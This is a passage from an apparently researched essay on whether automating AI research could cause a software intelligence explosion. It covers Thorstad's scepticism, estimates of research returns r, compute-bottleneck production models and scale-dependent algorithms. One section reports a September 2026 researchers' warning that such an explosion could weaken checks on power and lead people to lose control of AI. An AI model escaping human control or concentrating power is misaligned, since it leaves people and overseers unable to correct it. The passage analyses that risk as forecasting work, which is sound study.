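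Harris (2024) summarized Thorstad's paper for a general audience in *Summary*, and several researchers replied in the comments. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI pointed out that standard models of economic growth already include strongly diminishing returns to research, and still predict hyperbolic growth once AI can replace human workers and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He considered them one of several reasons for doubt, and was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh them all. He added that his paper was about the technological singularity, not the economic one. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, couldn't see the distinction, since economists generally treat technology as the main source of long-run growth. Harris partly sided with Thorstad. He thought automating most work was a much weaker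 claim than producing machines able to overpower everyone.

One commenter replied to the objection about bottlenecks that the inputs to AI can partly replace one another, so a developer short of data can use more compute to generate it. Another doubted the objection because similar bottlenecks hadn't kept machines from far surpassing people at chess and Go. The same commenter argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves, since we have only just become able to try. If so, intelligence far beyond ours may be possible, but the argument doesn't show how quickly anyone could reach it.

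Thorstad is right about Turing, because one example from the 1930s and 1940s can't support a claim about 49 consecutive generations. His general case is weaker. The chip record suggests that runaway growth is possible even while ideas get harder to find. Ord's point that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength also provides at least one answer to Thorstad's challenge to name an exponentially growing metric, though nobody has shown that strength at chess tracks the ability to design machines. Thorstad and Sevilla still disagree about the starting assumption. Thorstad treats an explosion as very unlikely until someone gives strong evidence for it, while Sevilla treats accelerating growth as the normal prediction of good models, so the sceptic has to explain why AI would be different.

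### How often technologies jump

One starting point is how often technologies have jumped in the past. AI Impacts, a research group founded by Katja Grace, spent several years studying this. *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020) examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each new record by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once, and counted it as large if it delivered more than 100 years.

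They found ten events that clearly passed this mark, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than any before it. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but on an average trend only 1.4 per cent of new data points were large jumps.

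These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, large discontinuities are uncommon but not extremely rare. They are also not explosions. The Great Eastern was an enormous ship, but it was not used to build larger ones. After most of the ten events, the trend continued from a higher level.

Nuclear weapons depend on a real threshold in quantity. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked up uranium and graphite until each fission caused on average slightly more than one further fission, and the reaction sustained itself. Yudkowsky has used this reactor as an analogy for an intelligence explosion. The size of the pile mattered because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. In Ord's model of automated research, by contrast, more compute speeds everything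 up without changing the exponent, so adding compute alone wouldn't take the process past the threshold for an explosion.

### Who does the research

Continued growth could turn into an intelligence explosion if AI took over research from people. Until then, people are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work instantly, people would still have to do the remaining 1 per cent, so research would go only a hundred times as fast. That limit disappears only when AI does all the work, so most of the speed-up comes at the very end of the handover, even if the handover is gradual.

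More compute helps bring that point closer by making systems more capable, but no fixed number of FLOP corresponds to it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the estimate Ord cites, a system that would take 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in five years. After the handover, growth on a fixed stock of hardware accelerates only if the returns to software research, r, are above 1.

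People also have some say in whether to hand the work over. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people or their machines not to build the next generation. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, is less hopeful. In an essay of November 2026, he argues that if there is a threshold at which AI can start an explosion, developers will reach it, and that halving the pace of progress would only move the date from, say, 2032 to 2037. He calls such a delay "small potatoes". That seems too dismissive, because five years is a long time in AI research, and researchers could use some of it to find out whether the threshold exists.

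Smith also doubts, more persuasively, that an explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way, or even easy to tell apart from it. He says that in three years AI has gone from being unable to add two numbers to solving problems that no human mathematician could solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. At the current steady rate, he expects machines to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

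Smith does believe there are thresholds of usefulness, and a great many of them. A technology usually spreads when it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. It then raises productivity quickly where it is adopted, but the effect is soon over. Smith cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machinery. A program that drives a lorry slightly too badly for anyone to insure is worth almost nothing to a haulage firm, while a slightly better one could replace its drivers, even though the two might be close together on a scaling curve.

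## If hardware stood still, could better software alone take off?

Most people who now expect an intelligence explosion think it will come from AI systems taking over the research that makes AI software more efficient, rather than from extra chips. They think this could start a runaway even if nobody built another data centre. Such a software intelligence explosion could be much faster than Solomonoff's hardware loop, because a new algorithm can be used without building a factory first.

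Compute still matters at the start. A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading system of the time, and expect the number to reach millions within a few years. They guess that once AI could do all the research, software efficiency would double every month or two instead of about every six months. But the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

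This would be a single jump in the amount of research labour. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the feedback.

### Labour against difficulty

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles every time.

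The general model uses the two exponents in Ord's formula. λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is the amount of research labour and A is software efficiency, then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. While people do the research, L depends on how many researchers the laboratories hire. When AI does all of it, L equals C × A, where C is the compute available to run the AI researchers. Each doubling of A then doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the problems also get harder, which divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

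Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with Ord's exponent, p = 1 + λ − β.

Forecasters usually work with the ratio r = λ/β instead, because they can estimate it from past human research. If human labour L grows exponentially, the growth rate of software efficiency A becomes constant once L^λ and A^β are growing equally fast. A then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour. Cumulative research also grows as fast as labour in this case, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, growth accelerates after AI takes over the research.

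### Just above and just below the threshold

Suppose the first doubling after the handover takes six months and β is 0.5. Each further doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months the doublings take in total.

| Doublings completed | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 26 |
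| 10 | 84 | 60 | 45 |

With λ = 0.6, A would reach infinity after about seven and a half years, and with λ = 0.4 it never would. Yet the two cases complete their second doubling less than a month apart. Even the tenth doubling takes about three months with λ = 0.6 and eleven with λ = 0.4, which is a large difference but hardly a sudden break. Crossing the threshold therefore need not cause a noticeable change, even though the threshold is mathematically sharp.

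*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In that model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and the point at which it does so isn't tied to a particular level of capability. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying.

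Forethought's own examples are more dramatic because they start with a doubling time of one month and leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If r is 3, the doublings take 30 days, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 and so on, for a total of less than three months. Changing λ to 0.5 would raise the total to nearly five months. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, the doublings take 30 days, 41, 55, 74 and 100. Progress fizzles in this case, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months.

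### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Forethought gives a rough example for algorithms in general. The median rate at which algorithms improved on large problems was 28 per cent a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 per cent a year. The first rate is four times the second, so r would be about 4, though Forethought treats this figure with particular caution.

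Epoch AI made more careful estimates for five fields, which Forethought collects:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, used to allocate limited resources | 1.1 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of the five fields to modern AI. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers and estimated that r for image recognition was between 0.8 and 2.4, which is consistent with either a fizzle or a fairly strong explosion. A preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

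Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the benefit of better training, and they think this could as much as double r. Software research also gives models new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which could plausibly double r again. These adjustments bring their best guess for r to between 1 and 4.

But that guess comes from a period when compute was growing quickly, and holding it fixed could reduce r. Researchers would have less compute for experiments than they were used to, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) leaves open whether extra thinking could make up for that. Some past discoveries may also have been easy only because nobody had previously had enough compute to try them. Forethought therefore reduces its range to 0.5 to 2. The threshold is now near the middle of the range on a logarithmic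 scale, and most of the adjustments behind the range are informed guesses.

Davidson and a colleague, Thomas Houlden, later modelled how large a software explosion might be. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, and let r fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years' worth into the same time.

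Nobody expects r to stay above 1 forever, since a fixed set of chips limits how capable software can become. Forethought sees little reason to think that limit is just above human ability. Developers will probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so software should be able to learn more efficiently.

### How strong the loop is now

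The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the labour. Neither is true yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore break the loop into three links that researchers can measure separately:

- how much extra research effort improves software efficiency, which is roughly r
- how much better software efficiency raises the capability of AI models
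- how much more capable models add to research effort

The strength of the loop is the product of these three factors. If it is above 1, progress accelerates without growth in compute or the number of human researchers.

One estimate is that software efficiency triples every year. The number of researchers at the leading laboratories and the stock of AI chips have each also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

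They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points. If the return to research is 1, those points would have to double research effort to keep growth from slowing, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent per point of capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed its engineers about its model Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Capability had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would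 raise research effort by just under half, and the loop would have just over half the strength it needs.

Most of these numbers are uncertain, and in a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Higher productivity at engineering tasks also raises total research effort by less than the productivity gain, because research needs compute too. But one estimate they cite has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, so the same 9 per cent would be enough. The return is lower if effort has been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had risen 100-fold in six months.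 Cunningham and Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Most of the gap between his result and that of Cunningham and colleagues could come from the productivity figure. METR surveyed technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the gain over the same 16 points was in that range, each point added only 2 to 4 per cent, and by the Cunningham formula the loop would need to be about three and a half to seven times stronger.

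Naam also points to records of real research tasks at OpenAI. Even when a task would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models completed it without human help only 86 per cent of the time. Based on benchmarks, he would have expected one of the models available in July to complete 80 per cent of tasks about four hours long. In OpenAI's own research, the task length at which models succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but doubts that this explains a sixteenfold gap.

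This is good evidence that people still do an essential part of the work, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when they no longer have to. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of capability on research has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although *Iron Makes Iron* reports that critics attribute this to even faster growth in spending on compute. A loop that is too weak in 2026 could pass the threshold later with no change in r, because AI does a larger share of the research. Naam replies, correctly, that full automation would not remove the diminishing returns, but growth can accelerate despite them if r is above 1.

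The same point applies to an autumn 2026 study by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero, which Forethought also assumes, but ruling out an explosion would require β to be larger than λ. If Garicano and Imas measured progress in benchmark points, scaling laws would also imply a rising cost per point, whether r is above or below 1.

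### Whether AI labour resembles human labour

All the historical estimates of r are based on the work of human researchers. To apply them to AI, a forecaster must assume that a million automated researchers would run into diminishing returns at about the same rate as a growing field of human researchers. This assumption may be the weakest part of the optimistic case.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It takes the fruit it can reach, and running it for longer doesn't make it taller. METR found something similar when it paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents made their first gains for less money, but almost stopped improving once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents'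 result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, and it covers only one fixed level of capability. A better model might make more progress before it plateaus. The feedback loop depends on how much further each new model can get, which a plateau for one model doesn't show.

A similar problem affects λ. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel has some of the steepest diminishing returns in AI. A large group of agents solves many problems faster, but adding more agents helps little with harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. The extra speed could still be very useful if AI research consists mostly of moderately difficult problems, but if progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, λ could be close to zero for additional copies, and r would be too.

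But a developer could use better software to make each copy think faster instead of running more copies. A researcher working at ten times the speed doesn't duplicate its own work as ten separate researchers might, so the effective value of λ would be higher than experiments with parallel agents suggest. Experiments on the training hardware would still take time, however quickly the researchers thought.

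AI may also be much better at some parts of the research than at others. Suppose that a model's training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited speed-up a growth spurt. While it lasted, it could look exactly like the start of an explosion. They also think AI progress could speed up in a narrow range of abilities, such as optimising code, while AI improves more slowly at the harder-to-test work that most of the economy needs.

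Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that both sides expect automated research to speed up progress but disagree about whether something would stop the speed-up from becoming explosive. More historical data may not settle this, because labour, compute and software all grew together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

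### Training time

Even if software research yields good returns, researchers could be left waiting for their next model to finish training. Forethought replies that they could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the wait. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could make a run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better system. With the same gain each time, a two-month run would be followed by one of 20 days, then one of about a week, and all the runs together would take three months.

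Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that each run is somewhat shorter than the last. A true singularity also requires the runs to shorten quickly enough to meet Ord's Zeno condition. Cutting each run to a third of the previous one's length would easily meet it, but a developer would have to find a 30-fold gain every time to keep doing that on these terms. Improvements that need no long training run, such as better prompts and better tools around a model, could provide some progress while a run is under way.

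### Does growing compute make a software explosion more likely?

Forethought holds hardware fixed to simplify the question, then adds that because hardware will in fact keep growing, an intelligence explosion should be even more likely. There is a good objection to this inference.

The growth rate of effective compute, in doublings per year, is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and software efficiency. If physical compute doubles once a year and software efficiency doubles twice, effective compute doubles three times a year. Growth stays exponential as long as those two rates hold, and becomes faster than exponential only if at least one of them rises. If software's growth rate rises because of its own feedback, a software explosion is already happening without any new chips. If hardware's growth rate rises, AI must be speeding up the design or production of chips, which is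 a separate and slower feedback loop.

More compute also produces better software, because laboratories can run more automated researchers and more experiments. The model already includes the extra researchers, in the factor C^λ. But if r is below 1, exponential growth in compute cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion. Software efficiency eventually grows exponentially too, with r/(1 − r) doublings for each doubling of compute.

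The resulting growth could still be very fast. For each doubling of compute, software would double once if r = 0.5, four times if r = 0.8, and 19 times if r = 0.95. If compute doubled every year and r was 0.8, software would settle at a doubling every three months. If it had previously doubled every six months, people would see a marked acceleration and might well call it an explosion, but the growth rate would then level off.

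Better replies are available if r can change. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. Some algorithms may be useful only to developers with a lot of compute. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of such improvements and r would fall, whereas a growing stock could keep r above 1 for longer. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected more compute. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for other algorithms and perhaps find some.

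Timing could also matter. If r falls as easy ideas run out, an explosion is more likely when AI takes over research while many of those ideas remain, and abundant compute could bring that date forward. If more capable AI earns more money, developers can use it to buy more compute, so compute need not grow at a fixed exponential rate. Cunningham and colleagues find that the strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop and an economic loop could together cause an acceleration that neither would alone.

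The objection is therefore correct if compute grows at a fixed rate and r stays the same, but it doesn't justify ignoring compute when judging whether any kind of intelligence explosion will happen.

### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion that compressed years of progress into months or less. One developer might then command an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. They thought this could bring medical cures forward by years, but also that society might fail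 to adapt, checks on power might weaken, and people might lose control of AI, which in the extreme case could lead to extinction.

Their evidence includes figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Some extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months.

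The authors call those extrapolations tentative and say only that automation could cause an explosion. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to its conclusions. Naam finds another reason for caution in Anthropic's data, which include no research task that AI completed entirely by itself.

The Anthropic figures are about how soon AI might take over the research. They don't show whether r would be above 1 afterwards, and progress could still slow down even if AI did every task in a laboratory. But much of the warning would hold even if r were below 1. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, software goes through five doublings in ten months, which would have taken two and a half years at one doubling every six months.

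## Would a shortage of compute or data stop a software take-off?

AI research depends on experiments, because nobody can reliably work out in advance whether a change to a model's design or training will help. Researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the losses. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips could design a thousand times as many experiments, but it wouldn't have the compute to run them all.

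Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute: running automated researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. If the stock of hardware is fixed, using more compute for one leaves less for the others.

An optimist can answer that better researchers waste less compute, because they choose more promising experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. A sceptic replies that these savings have a limit. Once every experiment is as informative as possible, progress depends on how many the laboratory can run, and if ideas keep getting harder to find, each one takes more experiments than the last. Tom Davidson, who sets out this exchange in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software explosion but argues that it probably wouldn't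 stop one in its early stages.

### A ceiling on speed

Both sides use a formula that economists call the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of cognitive labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), and each doubling of labour raises the pace by the same percentage, however much labour there already is. If ρ is below 0, a shortage of compute limits the pace, no matter how much labour is added.

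That limit is the value Y approaches as L grows while K stays at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), this is 2^(−1/ρ), so progress can speed up at most 32-fold (2^5) if ρ is −0.2 and at most fourfold (2^2) if ρ is −0.5. The table shows the speed-up for different amounts of labour.

| Labour compared with today | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
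|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | unlimited |

A laboratory with ten times the labour would have trouble telling which column of the table applied to it. A ceiling on research effort can still allow very fast progress, since a 32-fold speed-up would fit a decade's work into less than four months. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, progress under that ceiling must eventually slow.

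Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the ceiling is probably low. Epoch cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), this gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of a little under sixfold. Epoch concludes that a software take-off would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold, though Davidson says he can't trace that figure. Epoch admits that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, but thinks that the rest of the economy is a reasonable guide. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software-only explosion mostly for the same reason, together with the need for real-world data.

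### Are AI laboratories like factories?

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research would change it by many factors of ten. Their estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

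Factories also adapt to abundant labour. At first they lack the machines to use it well, but over the years they find methods that suit the new mix, so estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, and that they would need only one method that gets round the bottleneck. For example, they might extrapolate from small experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, or improve the tools around a model.

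The economic estimates of ρ he had heard of, from −1.2 to −0.15, imply that the speed-up has a ceiling somewhere between about twofold and a hundredfold. If a laboratory got trillions of superintelligent researchers tomorrow, he finds it implausible that they couldn't speed up progress even tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't manage 30-fold. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

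Much of this shows only that the manufacturing figures are a poor guide. If data from a twofold variation can't establish a ceiling of six, they can't establish a ceiling of a thousand either. Davidson's own range depends heavily on his judgement of what superintelligent researchers could do, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. He also thinks values within his range give similar results early on, although the table shows a threefold difference once labour has grown a thousandfold.

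His cautious overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. If software efficiency tripled every year, the same gain would take more than ten years.

Even a ρ of 0, which sets no ceiling, would make an explosion harder. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that a leading AI company spends about two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on researchers. If those shares reflect what each contributes, α is two-thirds, and doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 26 per cent. The returns to software research, r, then have to exceed 3 instead of 1 for growth to run away. Ho and Whitfill get an r slightly below 1 using growth rates from OpenAI and higher values from published papers, but all of these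 are too low once they allow for fixed compute. To account for this and related factors, Forethought already halved its estimates of r, whereas Ho and Whitfill divide theirs by three.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their wages, the research compute and the price of renting chips.

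Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, a company that wants to keep its costs down will buy a lot more compute per researcher. If it needs them in fixed proportions, the lower price won't change the ratio it uses. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to researchers rises when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute.

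When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in FLOP, they found a σ of 2.58. At that value, labour substitutes for compute so well that a compute shortage wouldn't prevent an explosion. But testing an idea for a very large model may take an experiment of nearly the same size, so the compute a researcher needs may grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

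The answers are opposite because a FLOP became far cheaper relative to a researcher's time, while a frontier experiment became more expensive, since training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies bought more compute per researcher. If compute is counted in FLOP, this suggests that they readily substituted it for researchers' time as it became cheaper. If it is counted in frontier experiments, it suggests that they had to buy more because each experiment required more.

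Both estimates have problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of a bottleneck. If counting FLOP were the right approach, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, but it did. The estimate with frontier experiments has a worse problem. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data contain no variation in the quantity this version is supposed to measure. The ratio may also be wrong. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions research which found that most research and development compute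 goes to producing data and to internal research rather than to final training runs.

Davidson argues from history that software progress doesn't depend on frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. He adds that as algorithms become more efficient, researchers can run more experiments at any given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu observe that this doesn't produce more frontier experiments, because the same efficiency gain makes frontier models more capable.

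In a comment on the LessWrong forum version of his essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson agreed with another commenter that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied enormously without either becoming a hard bottleneck. He thought this was good evidence against a low ρ for raw compute, but weaker evidence about frontier experiments. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left experimental compute out of its model of automated research.

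### Algorithms that need scale

Davidson's historical argument assumes that software would have progressed about as fast without bigger training runs. There is now some evidence against that.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train an equally good language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They started with a small transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that today's language models are based on. They changed or removed its modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold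 improvement, far less than 22,000-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage extrapolates to 352-fold at the training compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The change from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute to Hoffmann's also matters more at large scale, and contributes another factor of 3.7. The remaining changes contribute a factor of only 2.6, and multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

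Much of what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms may therefore be a few old ones yielding larger gains as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with the mixture of experts, a kind of transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models show no progress against an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over it stays at a factor of two.

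If compute stopped growing, the software progress that depends on larger training runs would stop too. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that software efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all the progress at that fixed scale came from the transformer.

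Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches a similar conclusion. In tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a combined factor of 3.5. Improvements that need scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, though he relied largely on earlier papers to identify them. He also finds that the improvements that helped DeepSeek-V3 most were ones that work best at large scale, although people often cite this Chinese model as proof that clever software can replace hardware. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for one of Meta's Llama models.

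Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. They tested only pretraining, without reinforcement learning or better data. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but no one has measured this cleanly.

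Scale could also matter for discovering algorithms. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, Forethought researcher James Tillman and Davidson discuss how automated researchers would be affected by the fact that breakthroughs such as the transformer show their benefits only at large scale. A million automated researchers sharing a laboratory's chips would each have very little compute for experiments. Even with excellent judgement, they might discard an idea that would have been a breakthrough in a full-sized model.

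Whether a researcher with a small compute budget would miss a better algorithm depends on the algorithm. By Forethought's figures, the transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, so such a researcher is unlikely to have missed it. But Hoffmann's recipe was no better than Kaplan's at 10^20 FLOP. Researchers can also look for algorithms whose advantage is growing, even if still small. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper improvement with very small models, though they already knew to look for it.

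Josephson thinks Davidson underestimates how large a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory has become. It may use dozens or hundreds of the best chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale without a full training run. This explains how progress continued with fewer frontier experiments, but it also means the small experiments had to grow.

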